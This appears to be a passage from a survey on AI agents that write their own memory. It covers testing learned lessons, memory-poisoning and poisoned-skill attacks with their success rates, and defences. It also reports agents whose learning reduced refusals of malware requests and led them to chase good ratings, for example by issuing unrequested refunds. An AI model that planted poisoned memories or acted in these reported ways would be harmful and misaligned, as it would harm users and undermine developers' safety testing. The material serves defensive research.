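The researchers first studied untested lessons. After each task, an agent wrote a lesson in ordinary prose. The researchers compared the agent's scores with and without that lesson on the original task, on tasks that follow the same pattern, on tasks that look similar but call for something else, and on tasks it had already solved. They also rated each lesson's specificity, from low for a general maxim to high for a rule with explicit conditions and exceptions.

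Broad lessons did the most harm, both on the look-alikes and on tasks the agent could already solve. Errors built up most when the agent kept every lesson that improved performance on the original task. Some harmful lessons were sound rules stated too broadly, and adding a condition removed much of the harm while keeping much of the benefit.

This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that correct lessons often fail to transfer because they are too closely tied to one task. The two results are consistent if a lesson's advice is separate from its scope. "Keep requesting pages until one comes back empty" applies to many apps, but it needs a condition that excludes apps without pages.

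### A lesson as a hypothesis

FGSE makes this separation explicit. A model writes each lesson h in four parts:

h = (c, b, e, v)

The precondition c describes when the lesson applies. The behaviour change b describes what the agent should do differently. The expected effect e is a result that software can check, and the verifier v scores the whole task. The test then has four steps:

1. The software gathers eight tasks that the lesson should help with, 16 falsification tasks that might expose it as too broad, and 16 tasks that the agent already solves.
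2. The agent attempts these tasks with and without the lesson, which stays in a temporary copy of its memory.
3. The software compares the scores and checks for the expected effect.
4. Depending on the results, it stores the lesson, narrows the precondition and tests again, or rejects the lesson.

Some falsification tasks are near the edge of the precondition, some resemble the original task but violate the precondition, and some are decoys that look right but need different behaviour. They come from the agent's archive, variations on the original task, and a model that writes new ones. The software uses only tasks that the verifier can score.

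Let Δ(x) be the score on task x with the lesson minus the score without it. The software calculates:

G = the average of Δ(x) over the tasks the lesson should help with

P = the share of falsification tasks where Δ(x) < 0 or the expected effect is missing

D = the average drop in score on the solved tasks, counting any gain as zero

It stores the lesson only if all three conditions hold:

G ≥ η, P ≤ δ and D ≤ β

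The lesson must produce a gain of at least η where it should help, fail at a rate of at most δ where it might be too broad, and do at most β damage to what already works. The defaults are η = 0.03, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01. Taken literally, the definition of P penalises a lesson that rightly stays inactive, because its expected effect is then missing. The expected effect presumably has to mean "if the rule applies, this should happen".

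An invented case with the payment app from earlier sections shows how the rule works. After missing the later pages, the agent proposes this lesson:

- Precondition: the task asks for a total or a count from a list in an app.
- Behaviour change: keep requesting pages until one comes back empty.
- Expected effect: if the rule applies, the answer covers the whole list.
- Verifier: the benchmark's own check of the final answer.

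The agent solves two of the eight target tasks without the lesson and seven with it, so G = 5/8 = 0.625. On the falsification tasks, the lesson causes two failures, so P = 2/16 = 0.125. In both, the app ignores page numbers and sends the full list every time, so the agent never sees an empty page and runs out of steps. One of the 16 solved tasks now fails for the same reason, so D = 1/16 ≈ 0.063. The gain is large, but the lesson fails the other two conditions.

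All the failures share a feature, so the software narrows the precondition to require that the app's documentation list a page number among the inputs. On a new set of tests, the gain falls to 0.5 but the failures disappear, so the software stores the lesson. It revises a lesson only once, and rejects it if the second test fails.

In a real case from the paper, an agent had learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned the word "reschedule". The rule raised scores on target tasks by 10.4 points but failed on three of the 16 falsification tasks, for example when the user wanted a second event. The revised rule applied only if exactly one event matched and the user asked to change its time. It raised target scores by a smaller 7.6 points but failed on none of the falsification tasks.

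### How strict the rule is

A single failure among the 16 falsification tasks gives a rate of 6.25%, which is above the 5% limit and blocks the lesson. If the verifier gives only a pass or a fail, and the agent attempts each task once, one new failure among the 16 solved tasks also blocks it. By contrast, one extra success among the eight target tasks is enough to show a gain.

The rule can still let a bad lesson through. A lesson that fails on 10% of such tasks has about a 19% chance of passing 16 of them (0.9¹⁶). To be 95% confident that a lesson's true failure rate is below 5%, the researchers would need 59 randomly chosen tasks without a failure. They prove a guarantee for a version of the rule with safety margins, but their experiments use the averages without those margins. The software picks tasks that are likely to make a lesson fail, and with eight tests this exposed about twice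 as many bad lessons as random choice.

The rule can also reject a harmless lesson. Suppose an agent fails by chance on 5% of its attempts at tasks it can normally solve. If it attempts each of the 16 solved tasks once with the lesson and once without, it will do worse with the lesson on at least one task about 54% of the time, even if the lesson has no effect. The researchers reduce this problem by averaging repeated runs and, where the environment allows it, by using the same random choices with and without the lesson.

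In one run with 380 candidate lessons, FGSE stored 104. It rejected 101 others that had met the minimum gain but failed on an average of 22.8% of the falsification tasks. An agent that stored every lesson meeting the minimum gain would therefore have stored about as many risky lessons as sound ones.

### Results with and without each test

The table gives results with DeepSeek-V3.1. A stored lesson counts as harmful if it lowers scores on held-out tasks by any amount. Regression damage is the average drop on tasks the agent could already solve.

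| Version | WebArena success | Harmful stored lessons | Regression damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSE | 39.8% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Without falsification tasks | 37.4% | 10.6% | 4.1% |
| Without solved tasks | 38.2% | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| Without target tasks | 36.8% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary prose instead of four parts | 35.6% | 11.3% | 4.8% |
| A language model's verdict instead of a verifier | 36.7% | 9.4% | 3.9% |
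| Without monitoring after storage | 39.0% | 6.5% | 2.6% |
| ACE, learning during the test | 26.4% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 20.6% | 10.9% | 4.4% |

Each test reduces harm, and of the three sets of tasks, the falsification tasks reduce it most. Their effect on the success rate is much smaller, at 2.4 points, probably because a bad lesson affects only the tasks where the agent retrieves it.

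FGSE's lead over other systems is weaker evidence for the method than the comparisons between versions of FGSE. FGSE beats ACE by 13.4 points on WebArena, but removing any one part of FGSE lowers its score by at most 4.2 points. Either the parts can largely substitute for each other, or much of the lead comes from something other than testing. The paper also lists harmful-lesson rates for some agents that ordinarily store nothing, such as a plain tool-calling agent, and it isn't clear what these agents had stored.

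The average damage of 1.3% is above the rule's limit of 1%. It was presumably measured on fresh tasks, since no lesson that did that much damage could have passed the test. Somewhat worse results are expected on fresh tasks because some lessons pass partly by luck.

This is one reason to keep checking lessons after storing them. Whenever the agent uses a lesson, FGSE records whether the expected effect occurred and whether the score was acceptable. Recent violations count more than old ones. FGSE stops retrieving a lesson that has too many violations but keeps it in an archive for inspection. Without this monitoring, violations rose from 3.1% to 10.6% of uses.

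### Comparing attempts and merging lessons

An agent can also get better evidence by looking at more attempts before it writes a lesson. In *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempts each task eight times with the same memory. The same model, given different instructions, judges whether each attempt is a failure, a genuine success or a fluke, meaning a correct result reached for the wrong reasons. The model reflects on the failures and flukes, then compares all eight attempts and writes one lesson that states when to use it. If all eight are genuine successes, it writes no lesson.

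Next, the model compares the new lesson with similar ones in memory. It discards duplicates. If two lessons conflict, it writes a replacement explaining when each piece of advice applies and deletes the old entry. All other entries keep their exact wording.

Song and colleagues tested several ways of writing and updating lessons on WebArena with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Memory | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 64.2% |
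| Separate lesson from each attempt, only adding | 61.3% |
| Lesson from comparing attempts, only adding | 70.1% |
| Lesson from comparing attempts, free rewriting of old entries | 54.6% |
| Lesson from comparing attempts, adding and deleting (Hippo) | 72.9% |

Most of the gain came from comparing attempts. Freely rewriting the stored lessons did worse than having no memory, which fits the context collapse seen in Dynamic Cheatsheet. Contrast between successful and failed attempts also seems to matter. On later tasks, lessons from batches of mostly successes with at least one failure added 23 points, compared with 3.3 points for lessons from batches of eight failures.

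Deleting and merging lessons added only 2.8 points in this experiment, but much more over a longer run. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a stream of software bugs and regularly tested it on the first 50 tasks and on 50 unseen ones. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank both helped at first, then fell below the agent without memory on both sets, although their stores were still growing. After 400 tasks, Hippo solved 86% of the first 50 tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, while a version that only added lessons solved 72% and 66%. By then, Hippo's store held 83 entries and ReasoningBank's held 665.

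This is good evidence that a memory can go from helping to hurting as entries accumulate, though it comes from one sequence of tasks, and the two versions of Hippo differ by seven and eight tasks. Song and colleagues suggest that new entries crowd out useful old ones during retrieval, and that the agent keeps retrieving misleading entries. The experiment can't separate these two causes. *When Should Agents Remember?* reports a similar pattern, in which an agent that stored every lesson improved, levelled off and then got worse.

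Hippo's results on WebArena depend partly on unusually rich feedback, because the judge has access to the correct answers. One task was to add up a month's spending on food, and all eight attempts failed. According to the judge's comments, the total should have included some overlooked items and their share of the shipping costs, and this became a lesson. On a later question about home decoration, all eight attempts without memory answered $260.69, while all eight with the lesson gave the expected $265.69. The agent had learned how this benchmark treats shipping, which it could hardly have worked out alone. All eight attempts with the same lesson failed on another task, where splitting the shipping equally was wrong.

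On SWE-bench Verified, a set of reported software bugs, success rose from 81.5% to 88.5%. This gain is more convincing because the judge had no access to the correct solutions or the official results.

### Deleting lessons by their record

*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes ReMe, a system that relies mostly on evidence from ordinary use. A model writes lessons from each successful task. After a failure, the model reflects and the agent tries again, up to three times, and the software keeps the resulting lessons only if a retry succeeds. This test takes little extra work, but a retry can also succeed by luck or because a lesson contains details of that one task.

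For deletion, ReMe counts how often the agent has retrieved each lesson (f) and how many of those tasks succeeded (u). It deletes a lesson when:

f ≥ 5 and u/f ≤ 0.5

Cao and colleagues tested these rules with Qwen3-8B on 150 tasks from BFCL-V3, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly over a conversation. Storing lessons from every attempt gave 40.8% success, hardly more than the 40.3% without memory. Storing them only after successes gave 44.3%, and adding lessons from successful retries gave 45.0%. Deletion raised the average success rate to just 45.2%, but the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts rose from 64.7% to 68.0%, a gain of about five tasks.

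The deletion rule doesn't account for how well the agent would have done without the lesson. It will probably delete a lesson that doubles the success rate on hard tasks from 20% to 40%, but keep a useless lesson for easy tasks. On AppWorld, the same model with ReMe succeeded in 24.7% of attempts. If outcomes are independent, a lesson retrieved on typical tasks there has about a 90% chance of falling below the limit by its fifth retrieval. The updated memory still did better than a fixed one (24.7% against 17.1%), so frequent deletion didn't cancel out the benefit of new lessons. A fairer rule would compare each lesson's record with the agent's usual success rate on similar tasks, or occasionally withhold the lesson, as FGSE does in its tests.

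### When a model writes the lesson and the test

FGSE gets its scores from a verifier, but many agents don't have one. *Mem2Evolve* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that correct answers are unavailable. After each task, a language model judges the attempt and writes a critique. If the agent created a new tool, the model turns the critique into test cases and runs the tool on them. If the tool fails, the model revises it and tests it again with new cases until it passes. Written lessons go into memory after the model reflects on the attempt, without a comparable test.

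As with the tests that the Reflexion agent wrote for itself, a misunderstanding in the critique can carry over into the tests. Writing new tests in every round also gives a faulty tool more chances to pass. If it has a 20% chance of passing each new set and the revisions don't fix the fault, it has a 67% chance of passing within five rounds. A fixed set of tests that the model can't change would avoid this. Cheng and colleagues report an average score of 70.2% across eight benchmarks, compared with 63.8% for the best rival that creates tools, but these scores measure the whole system and provide little evidence about its tests.

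GenericAgent, another agent that builds up its own memory, has a simpler rule and keeps only what tool execution has confirmed. This should exclude invented file names and commands that don't work, but the agent could draw a wrong conclusion from a confirmed result. In the payment example, after a request returned 20 transactions, it could still conclude that there are only 20.

In the FGSE experiments, replacing the verifier with a language model's verdict, a weaker check, raised the share of harmful stored lessons from 3.6% to 9.4%. Song and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in Hippo, where one model acts, judges and updates memory, so a blind spot shared across those roles could keep a wrong lesson in memory.

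Verifiers make mistakes too. Hippo's judge flagged 412 of the 7,937 attempts that WebArena had accepted as correct, and in 345 of these the agent had given no answer. In one, the expected answer was "N/A", and the agent stopped after a single action. An earlier version of Hippo learned from a similar task to answer "N/A" if no project passed a certain threshold. It then answered "N/A" on three related tasks that did have answers, and failed all eight attempts at each. FGSE would be exposed to such errors because it takes the verifier's score as correct.

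Even with a sound verifier, some circularity remains. In FGSE, a model writes the precondition and some of the test tasks, and in some cases a model also decides whether the precondition holds. The tests may therefore miss situations that the model overlooks. The researchers' guarantee also covers only the kinds of tasks the software generates, which may differ from what users ask for.

### The price of testing

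FGSE can need 80 runs to test one lesson, because the agent attempts 40 tasks both with and without it, and FGSE may propose three lessons after a single task. Reusing earlier scores and running fewer tests reduces the number of runs, and the paper's best configurations used about 20 to 40 verifier calls per lesson. The paper's totals are hard to interpret because they show fewer model calls (about 555,000) than verifier calls (about 841,000), although an attempt at one of these tasks usually takes several model calls and needs only one final check.

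Eight attempts at a WebArena task cost $2.17 with Hippo and $1.93 without memory. One attempt without memory costs about $0.24, so learning from a task costs roughly nine times as much as doing it once. Song and colleagues argue that any such method should be compared with plain retries. On four of the five WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, while a single attempt with Hippo succeeded 71.8% of the time on average. Someone who can tell which attempt worked may therefore do about as well by retrying. Hippo is more useful when nobody can tell which attempt worked, or when later tasks are similar enough to earlier ones to justify the cost.

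ReMe's deletion rule needs no extra runs, but it can delete a bad lesson only after the agent has used it at least five times. Testing lessons in advance avoids the resulting failures and requires tasks that the agent can repeat safely, with a reliable score each time. Benchmarks provide such tasks, but an agent that sends emails or cancels orders would need a realistic copy of its working environment, or a person to review each lesson before it is stored.

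## Poisoning through an agent's own memory

The mistaken lessons described so far were accidental, but an outsider can also plant false or harmful information where an agent will read it. The agent can then store that information and rely on it in later sessions. Researchers call this memory poisoning.

### How outside text becomes the agent's own lesson

Suppose an agent manages a user's email. During an unrelated task, it reads a stranger's message claiming that a supplier has a new contact address, and the claim becomes part of the trajectory. At the end of the session, the model condenses the trajectory into notes, one of which gives the new address without mentioning the stranger. Weeks later, the user asks the agent to send the supplier a contract, and the agent retrieves the note. It has no way to tell whether the address came from the user or from someone else.

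A language model takes in all its text as one sequence, whether it comes from the user, a web page or a tool. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that models can't reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a statement came from. Summarising makes this worse. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, information about sources is usually lost first, because a summary merges many episodes with known sources into one text that doesn't record them.

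An ordinary prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, works only while that text is in the context window. To affect another session, the attacker has to get the agent to read it again. Memory poisoning needs one successful write, after which the agent brings the text back by itself. The chance that it affects a given later task is:

P = s · k · f

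Here s is the chance that the agent stores the text, k is the chance that it then retrieves the text for that task, and f is the chance that it acts on the text. With the made-up values s = 0.9, k = 0.5 and f = 0.25, P is about 11%. Over ten later tasks, the chance of at least one harmful action rises to about 66% if the tasks are independent.

### What the attacker needs

Early attacks assumed a lot of access. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, say that AgentPoison (2024) requires an attacker who can write directly to the memory store, while MINJA (2025) requires one who can talk to the agent and get it to store a harmful record. They consider both unrealistic for a personal assistant, since the attacker would need the user's credentials. Other attacks, including MemoryGraft (2025), need only content that the agent reads while working. Torres and colleagues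 object that the researchers who developed these attacks tested them on agents they had built themselves. One of these attacks also required the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simple removal of duplicates would prevent.

The objection to MINJA is weaker when all of an agent's users share one memory, because any user can then affect the others through ordinary queries. Dash and colleagues exclude shared memories from their study because they consider them a stronger form of access.

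Torres and colleagues tested five existing memory designs (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) with four language models. Each agent first built a memory from a simulated working week. In each of 16 scenarios, the attacker then sent a single email or calendar invitation, and the user later made a harmless request. The agents stored the harmful content in about 98% of cases and acted on it in about 60%.

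The 60% is more informative than the 98%, which mostly reflects the fact that these agents turn every incoming message into a memory. ExpeL had the lowest rates, from 28% to 63% depending on the model, apparently because it treats memories as examples of past work rather than as facts. But when Torres and colleagues tried a standard prompt injection, ExpeL obeyed it immediately in 92% of cases, while most of the other agents almost never did. Resistance to one kind of attack therefore doesn't reliably predict resistance to the other.

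The researchers' own criticism partly applies to their study. None of the five memory designs was built as an office assistant, so the researchers adapted them all and changed what MemoryOS stores. But other people created the designs, and the attacker needs only the user's email address.

### Four routes into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four ways in which text gets into an agent's lasting memory:

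1. The agent obeys an explicit request to remember something.
2. A standing instruction tells the agent to save anything relevant, and the model decides what qualifies.
3. The context window fills up or the session ends, and the model compresses the history into notes.
4. The agent turns a completed task into a skill.

Only the first route requires the attacker to give an instruction. In the other three, the model selects what to keep, so the attacker only needs to supply content that seems worth keeping.

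The researchers trace these routes to nine weaknesses. Two are the models' difficulties with instructions and sources, mentioned above. Two are in the prompts, which are vague about what to save and don't instruct the model to consider sources when it compresses the history. The other five are in the surrounding software, which usually checks nothing between the decision to save and the save itself.

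The study tested six classes of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. Its benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 cases. In each case, the agent encounters the attacker's text during a task, and a new session then tests whether the agent acts on what it stored. The "used" columns count only cases in which the agent had stored the text.

| Attack | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, used | HERMES, stored | HERMES, used |
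|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect on a condition | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition, so that a summary keeps the claim | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

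Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents are easier to exploit when they write to and retrieve from memory more aggressively. HERMES saves more freely, compresses its notes sooner, and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it decides to search for them.

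The explanation is plausible, but the two agents differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. In many cases, the researchers gave the agent the attacker's text directly, labelled as external data, so the rates may differ from those with a real inbox or browser.

The simplest defence is a narrower rule about what the agent may save, and OpenClaw's results suggest that this helps. The agent also loses any useful experience the rule excludes, and MPBench doesn't measure that loss.

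### What happens after storage

A harmful text stored in memory may have no effect. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed such texts through 155 sequences of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the messaging app Slack. An attacker's text appeared once, in the result of a tool call. The agent then carried on with ordinary tasks and updated its memory after each. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the sequences that stay within one kind of work. For the last column, another model had revised the attacker's text to suit each memory system.

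| Memory system | Text stored | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Followed, share of later tasks | Followed at least once, share of runs | Same, with revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

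Four of the five systems stored the text almost every time, so most of the variation comes from retrieval and from what the agent did next. In one run, Graphiti stored the text word for word, but its search returns only short statements about how things are related, and those left out the harmful part. This protection is accidental, and the search would presumably omit a useful instruction too.

Letta is an example of why the share of tasks affected and the share of runs affected both matter. The two figures are nearly equal, so in the few runs where the attack succeeded, it seems to have affected most later tasks. Letta keeps some memories permanently in the context window, which would explain this.

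The agent also wrote new copies of the harmful text into its memory. Among tasks in which A-MEM retrieved harmful content, that content included these copies 40% of the time with the original wording and 63% of the time with the revised wording. Deleting the first entry may not be enough to remove the text, as with mistakes that spread without an attacker.

A fuller memory weakened the attack. When the agents started with about 50 earlier conversations in memory and the tasks mixed all four kinds of work, Letta never followed the text, A-MEM followed it in 31.5% of runs, and Memora still followed it in 45.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute the general decline to retrieval, where the harmful entry has to outrank many harmless ones.

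In these longer runs, the agents succeeded at their ordinary tasks about as often as usual, so a user might notice nothing. However, A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 became worse at recalling the earlier conversations. In the shorter runs, task success was lower with the revised text than with the original for Letta (53.7% against 69.5%) and A-MEM (60.7% against 72.3%), but higher for Memora, so there is no consistent effect on ordinary tasks.

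### Why filters for injected instructions miss so much

Companies already use filters that look for injected instructions, and these could in principle keep poisoned text out of an agent's memory. Dash and colleagues tested four. The best, PromptArmor, flagged 67.7% of the attacks and only 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84.4% of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those without. DataFilter caught 23% of all attacks and wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless texts, which would make an agent nearly useless. Retraining or adapting the filters for memory poisoning helped only a little overall, but slightly lowered PromptArmor's detection rate.

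Torres and colleagues found a larger gap. PromptArmor, this time running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of their attacks when the wording was commanding and 6% when it was descriptive or polite.

A filter of this kind looks for text meant to control the agent. The false message about the supplier's address contains no such text, and a true message about a new address would look the same. The false message is harmful because of who sent it and how the agent will use it, and the filter can't determine either from the wording.

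### Checks at writing and at retrieval

AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues propose, therefore considers the source as well. It checks each entry before the agent stores it and again before the agent uses it. In the middle of its three levels of strictness, a model scores the entry from 0 to 1 on four points: expected usefulness u, reliability r, type t (0 for a fact, 1 for an instruction) and origin o (0 for an unknown source, 1 for the user). The software then calculates:

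U = 0.6·u + 0.4·r

V = t · (1 − o)

The software stores an entry if its usefulness score is above 0.4 and its risk score is below 0.6. An instruction from an untrusted sender, whose origin score is 0.2, has a risk of 0.8, so the software rejects it. But a fact has a risk of zero whoever sent it, so the software stores any fact that looks useful enough, even if its reliability is zero. This probably helps explain why at least 70% of the attacks still got through with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

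At the strictest level, one model judges each entry on seven criteria, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way, and a second model looks for signs that someone has manipulated the first. This level let in an average of 15% of the attacks with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which couldn't apply the criteria reliably. Adding the check at retrieval brought the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour below 12% for those three models and to 20% for Llama.

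In tests with A-Mem, screening memory entries lowered the match between the agent's answers and the reference answers by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was larger with Llama at the loosest level, where it rejected useful and harmful entries alike. Screening also requires extra model calls for every entry.

These results are encouraging, but the attackers didn't know about the defence, and the researchers wrote their own usefulness test, which covers contacts, deadlines and meetings. The retrieval check discards directives unless they come from a trusted source. That suits a store of facts, but a lesson is a directive about how to act. An agent that learns procedures from websites or unfamiliar software would probably lose more of its usefulness under this rule than an office assistant does.

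### Keeping track of the source

Both checks require a record of where an entry came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, lists what a memory entry should record: its source, the time, who wrote it, the evidence for it, how certain it is, and the policy in force. Software can use these labels to separate untrusted material from what the user said, or to give the untrusted material less weight.

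*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) used a simulation to test a limit on how much an untrusted source could change an agent's beliefs. When the attacker's content passed through a tool that the agent trusted, it took on the tool's higher rating, and attack success returned to 100%. Attack success fell to zero only when the original source's label stayed attached to the content. The researchers describe this as a hard requirement but leave it to others to implement.

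The limit also blocks true corrections, not just lies. When the untrusted source was right and the agent's existing belief was wrong, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

It is hard to keep a label attached because models paraphrase and combine their inputs. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which covers the risks of letting agents write software, notes that treating everything derived from outside content as untrusted would be safer but could prevent much of an agent's useful work. Under that rule, one stranger's message in the context window in the email example would make every lesson from that session untrusted.

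*MemLineage* (2026) describes a partial solution that attaches labels to memory entries, so a lesson derived from outside content keeps its label in later sessions. Fides, a strong existing defence against prompt injection, tracks labels while the agent works but erases them at the end of each run.

Labels also help with repair. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* recommends giving agent memories version histories, expiry dates and a way to restore an earlier state, as databases have. It cautions that a format that reveals tampering can show that an entry has changed, but not that its content is harmful.

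### Harmful lessons from true experiences

Labels and filters are least useful when nothing in the memory is false. For example, the payment app lists 20 transactions per page. If an agent learns only from users whose transactions fit on one page, every attempt succeeds with a single request, and the agent may conclude that one request is always enough. Someone who could influence which attempts the agent learns from could cause this error without falsifying anything.

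Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured in *MemForm* how easily six models form such lessons. They changed the stored content, the evidence, the range of situations the evidence came from, the selection of experiences the agent kept, or only the order in which it processed them. They counted only questions that the agent answered correctly both with no memory and with a clean memory. On multiple-choice questions, the average share that the agent got wrong after these changes ranged from 35.2% with Claude Sonnet 5 to 84.0% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

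When the evidence came from too narrow a range of situations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved properly in 99.4% of cases within that range but in only 26.7% outside it. With the same set of experiences, the model behaved properly in 77.5% of cases after processing them in random order, but in only 42.1% after processing them in an order chosen to mislead it.

Five defences did little against this. The best of them, A-MemGuard, lowered DeepSeek's average from 58.8% to 50.6%, and most of that drop came from the attacks on order. It also turned 2.4% of the answers that had been right with a clean memory into wrong ones. A keyword filter changed nothing, as expected, since the text contains nothing suspicious. More complete evidence worked far better. The model behaved properly in 96.2% of cases when it learned from all the available experiences, compared with 28.8% when it learned from a misleading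 selection.

Pan and colleagues set these conditions directly, so the rates don't measure how often an outsider could create them in a working agent. None of the five defences tests a lesson on tasks just outside its proper scope, as the falsification tasks in FGSE do. Such tests seem better suited to this problem than a search for suspicious text.

### Poisoned skills

A harmful skill can do more damage than a harmful note because it directs a whole procedure. In tests on HERMES, more than half of the attempts to insert a harmful step into a new skill succeeded. HERMES also revises its skills after using them. Dash and colleagues warn that it treats any step that runs without an error as confirmed, so later revisions may build on the harmful step. MPBench doesn't test this because it follows each skill into only one later session.

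*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, two systems that write skills from successful attempts. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each skill was written from 15 genuine successes, but it applied a behaviour that was right for those tasks to others where it was wrong. The table shows accuracy on HANS and PAWS, which test whether a model understands how two sentences are related, and on DS1000, which tests data-analysis code.

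| Test | AutoSkill, no attack | AutoSkill, attacked | Trace2Skill, no attack | Trace2Skill, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 94.0% | 24.0% | 92.0% | 13.0% |
| PAWS | 80.0% | 57.6% | 78.6% | 3.8% |
| DS1000 | 53.6% | 44.1% | 53.6% | 36.0% |

Each HANS and PAWS question has two answers, so guessing would score roughly 50%. A score of 3.8% means the skill led the model to the wrong answer almost every time. The abstract reports a 95.7% success rate for the attack, but that is the highest of six results, and the lowest is 17.9%.

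The attacker in this study is also unusually powerful. They can choose which successful attempts the system learns from and attach explanatory notes to them, which a stranger sending an email can't do. On PAWS with Trace2Skill, the attack's success rate rose from 23.5% when the system learned from five attempts to 95.7% when it learned from 15. Limiting how many of a skill's examples can come from one source might therefore help, but it would slow learning for an agent with few sources, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test it.

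Systems that write skills reject some openly harmful material. In a preliminary test of two earlier attacks, they rejected 24 of 36 attempts outright, and only three attempts produced the complete harmful behaviour. This is weak reassurance, because the same two attacks succeeded 84% and 94% of the time on PAWS with Trace2Skill in the main comparison.

One of those attacks comes from *SkillJack* (2026), which found in two other systems that poisoned experience can look clean once the model has written it up as a skill, because the model uses its own words and drops the wording a filter might have caught. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) recommends checking an experience's source and relevance before turning it into a lasting skill.

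Agents can also pick up harmful skills that other people wrote. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which attackers placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace for agents and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) cites one study that found vulnerabilities in 26.1% of about 31,000 skills, and another that confirmed 157 skills as malicious. A vulnerability may be an honest mistake, so the 26.1% figure doesn't measure how many skills were written to do harm.

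## Human oversight of agents that rewrite their own memory

An agent's memory can make it less safe even when nobody is attacking it. A developer tests a model, decides that it is safe enough and releases it. If the model runs an agent that writes its own memory, that memory changes with every task, often without review. The developer tested the agent with memory M₀, which is usually empty, but a user who has given it 500 tasks is running it with M₅₀₀. The weights θ are the same, so the model's name and version number don't show the change.

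*SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, compares an agent A₀ before any updates with the same agent A_K after K updates. Each test task q comes with a safety constraint c_q. A simple measure of the change is:

drift = Pr(A_K violates c_q) − Pr(A₀ violates c_q)

Both probabilities are averages over the test tasks. Drift can happen without an attacker, because an agent can pick up unsafe habits by pursuing success at its tasks or by overgeneralizing from a user's feedback.

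### Fewer refusals after learning to fix bugs

The most detailed evidence comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean unintended, harmful changes caused by an agent's own learning. In one experiment, a coding agent called SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on 50 software bugs for three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests to write malicious code, with and without those strategies in its context.

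The model refused 99.4% of the requests (all but one) without the strategies and 54.4% with them. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% of requests (one) to 20.6% (33). The other 40 responses with the strategies were neither refusals nor successful attacks, so they presumably contained irrelevant or incomplete code.

The same learning raised the share of bugs the agent fixed from 46% to 60%. A developer who measured only this share would have counted the new memory as an improvement. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the general point that showing an agent has become more capable does not show that it is still safe.

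The lessons may not have caused the drop in refusals, because the instructions changed too. The prompt without memory only told the model that it was a helpful coding assistant, while the prompt with memory also encouraged it to use past strategies to complete the current task, which in this test was writing malware. Shao and colleagues didn't test the same instructions with irrelevant text in place of the strategies. Zhao and colleagues found that irrelevant text often works as well as real lessons, so the added instructions may have caused much of the drop. If so, deleting bad lessons wouldn't restore the refusals.

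The effect also appeared with another model and another memory system. Qwen2.5-72B used AgentNet, which stores successful and failed trajectories, on ordinary programming problems, and its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. This model was already much less safe at the start, when 53.1% of attacks succeeded, and that share rose to 75.0%.

### Learning what earns good ratings

An agent can also learn to do whatever people rated well, even when it isn't what the user needs. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a new request and six past interactions, three successful and three failed, in which a bad choice had earned good ratings. In one customer service case, the customer asked only about the exchange policy, but the agent issued a refund because refunds had been rated well before. In a medical case, someone had been shot,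 and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the memory. The table shows how many responses a language model judged unsafe when the models had the memory, in one run with ten cases per subject. Human judges disagreed with these verdicts on at most two of each model's 40 responses.

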